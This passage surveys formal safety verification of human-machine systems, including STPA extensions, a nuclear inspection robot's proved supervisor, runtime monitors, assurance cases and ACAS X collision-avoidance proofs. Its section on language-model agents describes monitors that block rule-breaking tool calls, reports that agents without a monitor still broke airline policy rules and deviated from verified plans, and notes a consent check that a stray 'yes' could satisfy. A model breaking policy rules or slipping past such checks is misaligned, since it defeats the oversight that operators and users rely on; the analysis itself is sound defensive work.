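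*Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* (Thomas and Leveson, 2012) gives STPA a mathematical structure for turning unsafe control actions into formal requirements and detecting conflicts between safety and other requirements.

### Unsafe combinations of commands

A team at MIT extended STPA in the same NASA programme that funded the air-taxi copilot. Ordinary STPA examines one controller's command at a time, while the extension, STPA-Teaming, examines combinations of several controllers' commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst asks when each would be dangerous. A separate table covers the order in which the commands start and end. Three controllers with three commands each would produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm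 that keeps the number manageable and automates part of the search.

The dressing robot can serve as an invented example. To get an arm into a sleeve, either the person pushes the arm forward or the robot pulls the sleeve up. Each moves at 8 centimetres per second and stops within half a second if the sleeve catches on the person's thumb. The fabric has 6 centimetres of slack. If only the person can push and only the robot can pull, four combinations remain:

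| Person | Robot | Slack used up after the sleeve catches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 0 cm | nothing happens |
| pushes | waits | 4 cm | safe |
| waits | pulls | 4 cm | safe |
| pushes | pulls | 8 cm | the sleeve wrenches the thumb |

Pushing and pulling are each safe alone, but if the person pushes while the robot pulls, they run out of slack even when both react as quickly as they should. The analyst then asks how this could happen. The robot might ask the person to push, wait a few seconds without a response, and start pulling just as the person begins to push. The air-taxi copilot's automatic switch after five seconds of silence carries a similar risk, because it could happen just as the human responds.

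The engineers could require the robot to stop pulling within *d* seconds of the person starting to push. In the worst case the person uses up 4 centimetres of slack and the robot 8*d*, so the sleeve is safe if 4 + 8*d* ≤ 6, which gives *d* ≤ 0.25. Calculating the limit this way is a better way to replace the word "timely" than asking for a reasonable number. But the 4 centimetres depend on the operator assumptions that the person pushes at no more than 8 centimetres per second and stops within half a second. Someone slower to react would need a robot that stops sooner or a looser sleeve.

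To help analysts explain such combinations, the MIT team lists nine dynamics of collaboration:

- *Working together:* cognitive alignment (whether the partners have the same picture of the situation), lateral coordination, and mutually closing control loops.
- *Who is in charge:* shared authority, transfer of authority, dynamic authority, and dynamic hierarchy.
- *Who is in the team:* dynamic membership and dynamic connectivity, which concern changes in the partners and in the links between them.

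In the example, the robot and the person share authority over the sleeve but lack cognitive alignment, because each believes the other is waiting.

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for the nine dynamics in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, from drone light shows to a system that steers an aircraft away from the ground. They found all nine, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems in use. They warn against treating the sample as representative. They found most of the systems while reading about teamwork, so the sample probably contains more collaboration than aerospace as a whole.

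There is some evidence that the extension finds causes of accidents that ordinary analysis misses. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. However, Kopeikin developed the extension and knew more about such systems by then. A fairer test would give the two methods to separate teams with equal experience.

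A more thorough search also finds more unsafe control actions to deal with. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of electric air taxis, proposes a way to rank them because STPA can generate so many. Ranking is sensible, but an action at the bottom of the list may never become a requirement, and then no proof will cover it.

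### Scenarios that are missing from the model

A proof, including those for the air taxi, cannot cover a scenario that nobody put in the model, and no hazard analysis fully removes this limit. *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis* (Sun and Fleming, 2022) presents STPA+, an extension of STPA developed in the same NASA programme to reduce such omissions. Analysts usually apply STPA to an existing design. With STPA+, they derive the design from the hazards, so that the model given to the checker already includes the dangerous situations. STPA+ concentrates on situations in which no component has failed.

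Part of STPA+ concerns timing. Safety requirements often restrict how someone carries out an action, such as how far to stay from other cars, but not when they may start it. Sun and Fleming give the example of a car merging into traffic from a lane that is about to end. The car must start to merge during one period, because otherwise it will run out of lane, and must not start during others, because the traffic leaves no gap. At any other time before the lane runs out, it may start or wait.

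Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car must start between seconds 6 and 8 if it hasn't already, and that there is no gap between seconds 5 and 9. A driver who waits until second 6 has no safe choice left. The car has to start before second 5, or slow down early enough to change the numbers. A model with only a rule about distances would not include this situation as a separate case, and an engineer might never ask whether the driver or the car is responsible for looking ahead.

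STPA+ also pairs every limit in the model with the assumptions behind it. Sun and Fleming's example is an electric air taxi descending to a landing site at a constant angle. One range of angles is achievable only if the battery has enough charge and the crosswind is weak enough. Another depends on the weight on board and the elevation of the ground. A third keeps the aircraft away from a neighbouring landing pad, and applies only in normal operation, because an emergency can require a steeper descent. The model may use angles that lie in all three ranges, as long as all the assumptions hold.

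STPA+ also includes a general design for the controller, which may be a person, a machine or both. Sun and Fleming list ways a decision can become unsafe without any failure: there is no safe option, a safe decision stops being safe, the decision comes too late, or the situation changes between the decision and the action. They write that adapting the general design automatically deals with all such scenarios. That is a strong claim for a paper that illustrates the method with short examples and leaves the details of the controller to later work.

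No method of this kind can show that its own list is complete. STPA-Teaming can go through every combination of the controllers and commands in the diagram, but if the diagram shows only the robot and the person, the list will have no row for a carer who walks in and takes hold of the sleeve. The entry for dynamic membership would prompt a good analyst to ask about visitors, but the analyst still has to think of the carer.

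Written assumptions offer some protection against unexpected events because a monitor can check them while the system runs. Sun and Fleming suggest using STPA+ to design a runtime monitor that intervenes when the system fails to act. If the model of an air taxi states limits for crosswind and battery level, a monitor can measure both and warn that the proof no longer applies, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Assumptions about people, such as that a person will stop within half a second, are harder to monitor because the person may already be hurt by the time the monitor detects that the assumption was false.

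## A nuclear inspection robot: proving the supervisor of an unproved system

Unlike the air-taxi copilot, many autonomous systems have no readable rules to check. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and a robot's navigation software works with estimates of the robot's position. Engineers can leave such a system unproved, add a much simpler program that can stop it, and prove properties of the simpler program instead.

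In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a supervisor for a small four-wheeled robot meant for routine inspections at a UK nuclear site. The robot runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's parts. Its navigation system uses a laser scanner to estimate the robot's position, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels. The safety system reads the same scanner and can send a stop signal. A third program, the orchestrator, sits between the navigation system and the wheels. It normally passes speed commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

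### One requirement, from hazard to proof

The hazard is a collision, which could damage the robot and spread radioactive material. The project's list of requirements gives the safety system four jobs: stop near an obstacle, go back to the start if there is an obstacle within a set range, go back if the battery is nearly empty, and leave if there is too much radiation. The researchers have built the first. Its wording changed on the way to the proof:

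| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm |
| FRET sentence | Whenever too_close, the agent shall eventually satisfy stopped |
| Temporal logic | G(too_close → F stopped) |
| Property checked | Always, if the agent believes "too close", it eventually believes "stopped" |

The "agent" is the safety program, and its beliefs are facts it stores. It has one rule: when the belief "too close" appears, send the stop signal and add the belief "stopped". Separate code adds "too close" when the shortest laser reading falls below 5 cm.

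The researchers checked the rule with AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible run of the program itself. This avoids the doubt about the Soar translator, because there is no translated model that might behave differently from the program. But AJPF has no "next" operator and can't express a deadline, so the researchers weakened "immediately" to "eventually", a limitation Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge.

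The property also concerns the program's beliefs rather than the robot's motion. The program adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the signal, without measuring the robot's speed, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed.

Benjumea and colleagues don't report how many states AJPF explored, but with one rule and two beliefs, the number must be small. More seriously, the check may not have covered the belief "too close". It replaced the laser data with an artificial environment that supplies beliefs at random, but the printed code for that environment supplies only "stopped". The listing is an excerpt, so another part of the code may supply the missing belief. If nothing does, the property holds vacuously. Checking a deliberately false property, as suggested for the copilot, would settle the question. AJPF should fail to prove that the agent never believes "too close".

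A second proof covers the orchestrator. The researchers modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which automatically proved three things:

- the orchestrator starts with no stop requested;
- it stores the latest stop message;
- it sends zero speed if that message requests a stop, and otherwise forwards the speed command unchanged.

The robot runs a Python program, and the Dafny version is a handwritten model of it. The two seem to differ in how a stop ends. In the Dafny model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it. According to the paper, the real orchestrator lets the robot drive again once no new stop signals arrive. If so, the robot would drive on without a supervisor after the safety program crashed, because a crashed program sends no stop signals, just as when the path is clear. It would be safer to have the safety program send a regular "all clear" and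 to stop the robot whenever that message is missing.

### The robot trials

The researchers tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. Its mission was to visit three inspection points and return. In simulation, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software to plan paths farther from unsafe areas. The safety system still had to intervene several times after this change.

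In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of trials, the robot's speeds or its stopping distances, so the tests show that the parts work together but not how often they would fail.

The guarantee still rests on several things that neither proof covers:

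- *Sensors.* The navigation system and the safety system share one laser scanner, so a fault in it can blind both. They also share the unverified software that flattens its three-dimensional readings into a two-dimensional scan. And a scanner measures distance from itself, while the 5 cm should start at the robot's edge, so someone has to convert one into the other correctly.
- *Timing.* Suppose the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 0.2 metres per second it needs 1 cm to brake, which leaves 4 cm, or 0.2 seconds, for the scan, the decision and the messages. At 0.5 metres per second it needs more than 6 cm and hits the obstacle even if the stop command arrives instantly. The list of requirements does include a speed limit, but without a number, and it assigns the limit to the unproved navigation system.
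- *The stop command.* In the Dafny model, the orchestrator sends zero speed only when the next speed command comes in. The wheels, the operating system and the ROS messages are all outside the proofs.
- *The operator.* No person appears in the property. But while an obstacle stays within 5 cm, the orchestrator blocks every speed command, including one to reverse. Unless the obstacle moves, somebody has to free the robot, and the project's own hazards include contamination of people who retrieve a robot by hand.

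Benjumea and colleagues concede that stopping is not always safe, for instance if the robot stops next to something dangerous, and that a hardware cut-off could do the supervisor's present job. They chose a program because they want the supervisor to do more later, such as drive the robot back to the door. That would make the proof harder, because the supervisor would need the robot's position. They suggest giving the supervisor its own stored route.

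Other work offers a way to restore the deadline. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a project on platoons, lines of cars that automatically follow one another. The team used AJPF to prove properties of each car's decisions and the timed model checker Uppaal to prove how long manoeuvres take. It also proved a theorem for combining the two kinds of result. Safe-ROS has no such theorem, so its two proofs remain separate.

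### Monitors that check the assumptions of a proof

The safety system is an example of run-time monitoring, in which one program checks a stated property of another while it runs. Model checking requires a model of everything the system might do, but a monitor only has to observe what the system is doing now, so it can supervise a system that nobody knows how to model. However, it may detect a problem too late for anyone to act.

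A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof, such as the air taxi's limits on crosswind and battery level. Dennis gives the example of a cruise control that receives four true-or-false inputs at each step: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These inputs have 16 possible combinations. The researchers assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10.

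The property was roughly that whenever the car stops being safe, it eventually brakes or becomes safe again. The assumptions made it much quicker to check:

| | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assumptions about the driver | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Both assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The original program overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. The researchers removed this override, which made the program faulty. The check without assumptions failed, but the check with assumptions still passed because the driver in that model never accelerated when it was unsafe. When they ran the faulty program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected that the driver had broken the assumption and raised a warning.

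The researchers wrote the assumptions once and generated both the model's driver and the monitor from that text. This avoided the manual matching that the air-taxi team had to do between its contracts and program properties.

Dennis leaves open what should happen after the warning, but mentions recording it, handing control to a person or switching to a fail-safe mode. Handing control to the driver would be a poor choice here, because the driver broke the assumption.

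### Proving that a monitor's code matches its specification

A monitor is a program too, and a compiler can introduce errors into it. NASA researchers write monitors in a language called Copilot (unrelated to the air taxi's copilot), which a compiler translates into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code does what the Copilot version specifies. The team finished the tool in just under a year, and proving the compiler itself correct would have taken far more work.

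The proof method is called bisimulation. It pairs each state of one program with a state of the other and then shows three things:

1. The two programs start in paired states.
2. From any paired states, one step takes both programs to paired states again.
3. At each step, both programs raise the same alarms with the same values.

It follows by induction that the two programs never behave differently, however long they run.

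Scott and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The Copilot version describes an endless sequence of temperatures. The C code keeps only five, in an array, and overwrites the oldest each time. Both start with five values of 19.5. In this run, the next two readings are 38.2 and 5.9:

| Step | Last five values in the Copilot version | Array in the C code | Average | Command |
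|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | none |
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 23.2 | heating off |
| 2 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2, 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 20.5 | none |

The C array holds the values in a different order from the Copilot sequence, but the C code stores the position of its oldest value. Two states form a pair if reading the array from that position, and wrapping round at the end, gives the Copilot sequence. The tool uses symbols in place of the temperatures, so one proof covers every possible reading. The starting states required five small proofs. The general step required 44, of which 10 showed that values match, 30 that the code never reads or writes outside the array, and 4 that the heating commands agree.

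The tool found several bugs in the Copilot compiler. In one, the C code for the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for an input of zero, although the specification required 0. NASA has since flown monitors checked in this way on drones at its Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before the changes happened.

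Some trust is still necessary. The tool analyses code compiled without optimisation, whereas users may install an optimised version. It relies on its own descriptions of how Copilot and C behave. It doesn't cover the response to an alarm, whether by code or by a person. It also doesn't establish that the monitor checks the right thing. If someone typed 81 instead of 18 in the thermostat, the proof would still succeed.

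### Assurance cases

A regulator who has to approve the inspection robot needs to know how all this evidence fits together. An assurance case is a structured argument that shows this. It breaks a claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe" into smaller claims, supports each with evidence such as a proof or a test report, and records the assumptions. In a case for the inspection robot, the AJPF and Dafny results would each support one small claim. A reviewer could also see that the claim "a stopped robot is safe where it stands" had no evidence.

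Evidence goes out of date when engineers change the design. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automated most of the work of updating it. They use RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software in which every diagram has an exact mathematical meaning. An engineer fits each requirement into a template in restricted English. Software translates the result into a formal statement, which a model checker or theorem prover tests against the RoboChart model. The software then attaches the verdict, whether pass or fail, to the corresponding claim in the assurance case. After a design change, the engineer reruns the process, and the new verdicts replace the old ones.

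One example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. Its battery holds 20 units and each move uses one. One requirement is that the probability of running out of power at any given office must be below 0.5. The model checker PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices, taking about 40 seconds for each on a model with 643,972 states.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A robot that was certain to run out of power, but equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices, would still pass, because the probability at each office would be only 0.125. The robot could also hardly fail the requirement that it make more than 8 moves on average before its battery is empty, since the battery has 20 units and each move uses one. The process correctly attaches both results to the claim that the robot delivers the mail, but a reviewer still has to judge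 whether the requirements support that claim.

Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a safety monitor that is meant to keep an underwater vehicle from colliding with anything, whether the operator or the vehicle's own software causes the danger. They proved that the monitor never deadlocks. A monitor that never gets stuck can still give the wrong command, so a safety case for the vehicle would need other claims too.

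Fitting a requirement into a template took 5 to 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues estimate that writing the formal statement by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes, and updating the assurance case another 1 or 2. The templates therefore save little time on the first run, and the benefit comes when the engineer reuses them after later design changes.

### Formal rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models book flights, edit files and run commands by calling software tools. Nobody can read a language model's rules, but each tool call is a discrete action that a supervisor can check before it happens.

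*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turned written company policies into formal rules. For example, an airline's policy became the rule that before cancelling a reservation, an agent must check that the passenger has not taken any of its flights. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. The agent then writes a plan, and Dafny checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can look in the plan for another way to finish the task.

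Blocking alone often leaves an agent stuck. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents frequently failed to find an allowed alternative in time. The plan in SOTERIA is meant to solve this. He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best rival method. On a harder set of tasks with files and documents, the figures were 18.6% and 11.6%.

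The safety result depended on the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks, because an agent doesn't always follow its plan. But the score of no violations counts only the rules that the monitor itself enforces, so it follows almost directly from the design. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that a supervisor without judgement enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. NOMOS accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. The inspection robot lacks this safeguard, and its safety program records that the robot has stopped simply because the program told it to stop.

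People check SOTERIA's rules in advance. Other designs also refer individual actions to a person. *Parallax* (2026) passes each proposed action through up to four levels of checking: fixed policy rules, a classifier, a language model and finally a human. In a test with 280 attacks, the rules blocked 43, the classifier 163 and the language model 73, leaving one for the human, who blocked it.

A separate test of the human level used 12 ambiguous actions, such as changes to a database and requests for extra privileges. Only 4 of the 12 went all the way to the human and back, and the system handled those 4 correctly. The "human" was part of the test software and gave whichever answer the test specified as correct, so the test assumes that a person replies in time and makes the right decision. It shows that the system obeys the answer but, like the tests with the air taxi's scripted pilot, provides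 no evidence about how people behave.

Even formal definitions can leave out the case that broke Property 8 in the air taxi, in which the user doesn't answer. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing such rules, includes an option to ask the user, but defines only what happens if the user permits the action or stops it.

*POLAR* (2026) is more cautious when the user doesn't reply. In one of its settings, when its safety check fails, it drops the action and asks the user to confirm with yes or no, so the action doesn't go ahead without a reply. This is a sensible default for cancelling a booking, but not for an aircraft that needs a working position sensor. POLAR also recognises consent by searching the user's recent messages for words of agreement, so a user who has just typed "yes" to a different question could approve an action without having seen it.

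## Collision-avoidance advice to pilots: a proof with the pilot's delay in it

The inspection robot's supervisor can stop the wheels itself, but an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. A proof that two aircraft stay apart therefore needs an assumption about how quickly and how firmly the pilot responds.

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the FAA decided to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examines TCAS's intended successor, ACAS X, which the FAA was still developing at the time. Both systems track nearby aircraft and give only vertical instructions, called advisories. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions,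 in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This zone is shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft, and the other aircraft, the intruder, must never enter it.

The version of ACAS X in the study had 16 advisories for a single intruder, and it could also stay silent. Three of them are:

| Advisory | What the pilot must do | Assumed delay | Assumed acceleration |
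|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Stop any climb | at most 5 s | at least g/4 |
| Climb | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | at most 5 s | at least g/4 |
| Strengthen climb | Climb at 2,500 ft/min or more | at most 3 s | at least g/3 |

The last two columns are operator assumptions, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table that scores every advisory in each of many sample situations. To calculate the scores, the designers gave a near collision a large penalty. They also gave each advisory a small penalty, because pilots won't accept a system that constantly interrupts them. The system may therefore stay silent or give mild advice when a stronger advisory would be safer.

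### A logic for decisions and motion

Nobody could realistically prove the whole table safe at once, because it divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, which would lead to at least half a trillion cases (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out where each advisory is safe, proved that it is safe there, and then compared the result with the table.

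The model checking that the air-taxi project used on its copilot suits this problem badly. The copilot's model moves in steps, but an aircraft moves continuously and could enter the puck between two steps. Pilots can also comply with a climb advisory in infinitely many ways. Jeannin and colleagues described the problem as a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions with continuous motion. They used differential dynamic logic, whose statements can contain both program-like choices and differential equations, and proved their theorems in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic.

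### The region where an advisory is safe

A climb advisory specifies a target speed *v* and a minimum acceleration *a*. Suppose for now that the pilot reacts at once. The pilot complies by accelerating upwards at *a* or more until the aircraft is climbing at *v* or more. The aircraft is on the lowest compliant path at every moment if it accelerates at exactly *a* until it reaches *v* and then climbs at exactly *v*.

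The advisory is safe if, at every moment along this lowest path, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. Call this condition L. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the ACAS X proofs as a case study, gives the theorem in a compact form:

**(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol**

- *init* contains simple facts, such as that certain constants are not negative.
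- *advisory; ?L ∪ skip* means that the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or leaves the old one in place.
- *acc* means that the pilot chooses an acceleration.
- *motion* means that both aircraft fly on for any length of time, with the pilot complying.
- The star means that all this can happen any number of times.
- The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and *nocol* means that the intruder is outside the puck.

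In words, if the first advisory is safe and every new one passes the test, no compliant flight ever leads to a near collision. The proof shows by induction that L holds throughout such a flight. L is true at the start, and it stays true while the pilot complies because the aircraft never drops below the lowest path. Any new advisory must also satisfy L. Whenever L is true, the intruder is outside the puck.

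The theorem also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns. Under these assumptions, it holds for any target speed, acceleration or puck size, because these appear in the proof as symbols rather than specific numbers.

L is slow to check billions of times because it contains the phrase "at every moment". Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a set of inequalities that a computer can evaluate directly, and proved it equivalent to L. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for generating such inequalities automatically.

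### Adding the pilot's delay

Another theorem allows for a pilot who does not react at once. It adds a clock that counts down from the longest permitted delay, δ. Until the clock reaches zero, the pilot may do anything within a limit on acceleration, including accelerate the wrong way. In the lowest path for a climb advisory, the pilot therefore pushes the aircraft down as hard as the limit allows for δ seconds, then starts to follow the advisory.

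The theorem holds for every value of δ, but a larger δ leaves fewer situations in which the advisory is safe. The system may withhold an advisory only if some advisory would still be safe after the pilot's delay plus the time until the system can next issue one.

### What five more seconds cost

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, 25 seconds apart. OPSGROUP, a flight-operations group, describes advisories as typically coming within about 25 seconds of the other aircraft. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. An acceleration of 0.25 g is about 8 feet per second squared. With a delay of 5 seconds:

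1. *Delay.* The aircraft stays level for 5 seconds and gains nothing.
2. *Acceleration.* It needs 25 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1 seconds to reach the climb speed, and gains 39 feet in that time.
3. *Steady climb.* It climbs for the remaining 16.9 seconds at 25 feet per second, and gains 422 feet.

The total is 461 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the steady climb lasts only 11.9 seconds and the total is 336 feet. The extra delay costs 125 feet of separation, more than the 100 feet that define a near collision. In general, an aircraft that starts level has gained

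**v(t − δ) − v²/2a**

by time *t*, once it has reached the climb speed.

The vertical distance lost to extra delay is the length of that delay multiplied by the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. A pilot who is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute therefore loses 50 feet for every extra second, or 250 feet in 5 seconds.

The table adds an encounter with only 15 seconds' warning, and a pilot who accelerates the wrong way before responding.

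| What the pilot does before climbing | Height gained after 25 s | Height gained after 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level for 5 s | 461 ft | 211 ft |
| Stays level for 10 s | 336 ft | 86 ft |
| Accelerates downwards at g/6 for 5 s | 266 ft | 16 ft |

If the pilot has 15 seconds' warning and stays level while reacting, a 10-second delay leads to a near collision but a 5-second delay does not.

### Comparing the proof with the real table

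Jeannin and colleagues tested the advice in version 13 of the ACAS X table. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory did not meet the proved condition but another advisory would have. In the first comparison, they checked about 196 billion situations in which the system had not yet issued an advisory. About 15 billion were counterexamples, and in another 10 to 13 billion, no advisory met the condition.

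In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980. We can check what happens:

| | Own aircraft climbs by | Intruder's height above the starting level | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot keeps climbing | 660 ft | 100 ft | 560 ft |
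| Pilot obeys "do not climb" at once | about 68 ft | 100 ft | about 32 ft |

Here the pilot is safer ignoring the advice, unless the system changes it in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

Most of the 15 billion were probably less serious. The proved condition is sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so an advisory can fail it without leading to a collision. ACAS X also often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters, and the full system resolved many of these by strengthening the advisory. The designers told the researchers that requiring every advisory to be safe for ever was too strict.

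### Advisories that change

The researchers therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. Their first paper on the proofs, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, did not include this idea.

The test for whether a climb advisory is safeable uses the lowest and highest positions that the aircraft could reach before the pilot starts following a second advisory. It checks whether the strongest available climb from the lowest position, or the strongest available descent from the highest, would avoid a near collision. The advisory is safeable if at least one of them would and if no near collision can occur before the pilot starts following the second advisory.

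They proved that advisories chosen this way prevent near collisions in a model where the pilot responds to each advisory at once. For the comparison with the table, they also varied the delays. They checked all 648 billion situations in the table against 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. The results below are for eight of the 16 sets.

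| Pilot starts following the first / second advisory after | Counterexamples, almost no acceleration while reacting | Counterexamples, up to g/2 while reacting | No advisory passes, up to g/2 while reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s / 1 s | 266 million | 399 million | 11.0 billion |
| 1 s / 2 s | 100 million | 164 million | 11.7 billion |
| 3 s / 5 s | 39 million | 669 million | 12.9 billion |
| 5 s / 7 s | 32 million | 899 million | 14.2 billion |

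The largest number of counterexamples is only 0.14% of the situations. A situation counts as a counterexample only if a better advisory exists, and a slower pilot leaves fewer situations in which one does. This is why the number of counterexamples falls from 266 million to 32 million, and the last column rises, as the delay grows. The fall does not mean that slow pilots are safer.

The remaining counterexamples can be dangerous because a later advisory may come too late. In one, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, 1,500 feet from an intruder that is also descending. They are 300 feet apart vertically and closing slowly, at 90 feet per second. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. If the pilot can't act on a second advisory until 7 seconds have passed, neither the strongest descent nor a reversal will avoid a near collision. An initial instruction to climb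 would have avoided it.

Jeannin and colleagues gave the designers test encounters based on these cases. The comparison tests the table very thoroughly but does not prove that it is safe. It covers only the sample situations, not those in between, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. It also assumes that the system knows exactly where both aircraft are.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The intruder also has a pilot, who may climb or turn at the wrong moment. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make independent decisions. They prove that the pilot receiving the advice has a winning strategy, meaning that some manoeuvre avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within stated limits. Their models include an intruder that changes its vertical speed, one that turns, and one that manoeuvres while the system changes its advice.

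In the model, the intruder's vertical acceleration never exceeds a fixed value, and the pilot's own aircraft can accelerate hard enough to counter any manoeuvre the intruder can make. These limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

This result requires more of the pilot than the earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids a collision, including the weakest. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that a suitable manoeuvre exists, but the pilot may have to manoeuvre more strongly if the intruder moves into the aircraft's path. In their general model, the pilot also chooses an acceleration as soon as the advisory arrives, with no separate delay. A proof for a pilot who responds late to a manoeuvring intruder would have to combine the two approaches.

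### What pilots do

The evidence on pilots comes from TCAS, which is based on the same assumptions about the first response: a delay of 5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.25 g. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The advisories came from a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace.

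One of their two grading methods allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then expects an acceleration of 0.25 g. A pilot who is on course to reach the required speed counts as following the advisory, even before reaching it. The results for climb and descend advisories were:

| Advisory | Checked after | Following | Weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 8 s | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
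| Climb | 12 s | 21% | 42% | 24% | 5% | 8% |
| Descend | 8 s | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Descend | 12 s | 31% | 37% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

Pilots did better when told to level off, with more than 60% following the advisory after 8 seconds.

The study does not give individual response times, because the radar data update only every 4 seconds. But most of the pilots who had not responded after 8 seconds were more than a little slow. Among those whose climb or descend advisory was still on at 12 seconds, 41 had shown no response at 8 seconds. Only one of the 41 had begun to comply by 12 seconds, and only weakly.

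*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 US encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. It counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although TCAS calls for 1,500. Even so, only 56% responded. The rate depended heavily on the situation, and was only 7% when aircraft were approaching parallel runways and the advisory was to reverse direction, usually from a descent to a climb.

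Ignoring an advisory isn't always dangerous. Pilots approaching parallel runways can often see the other aircraft, and US rules let them disregard an advisory if they have that aircraft clearly in sight and can keep a safe distance. Londner and Moss cite an earlier finding that 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. The European study did not look into why pilots ignored advisories.

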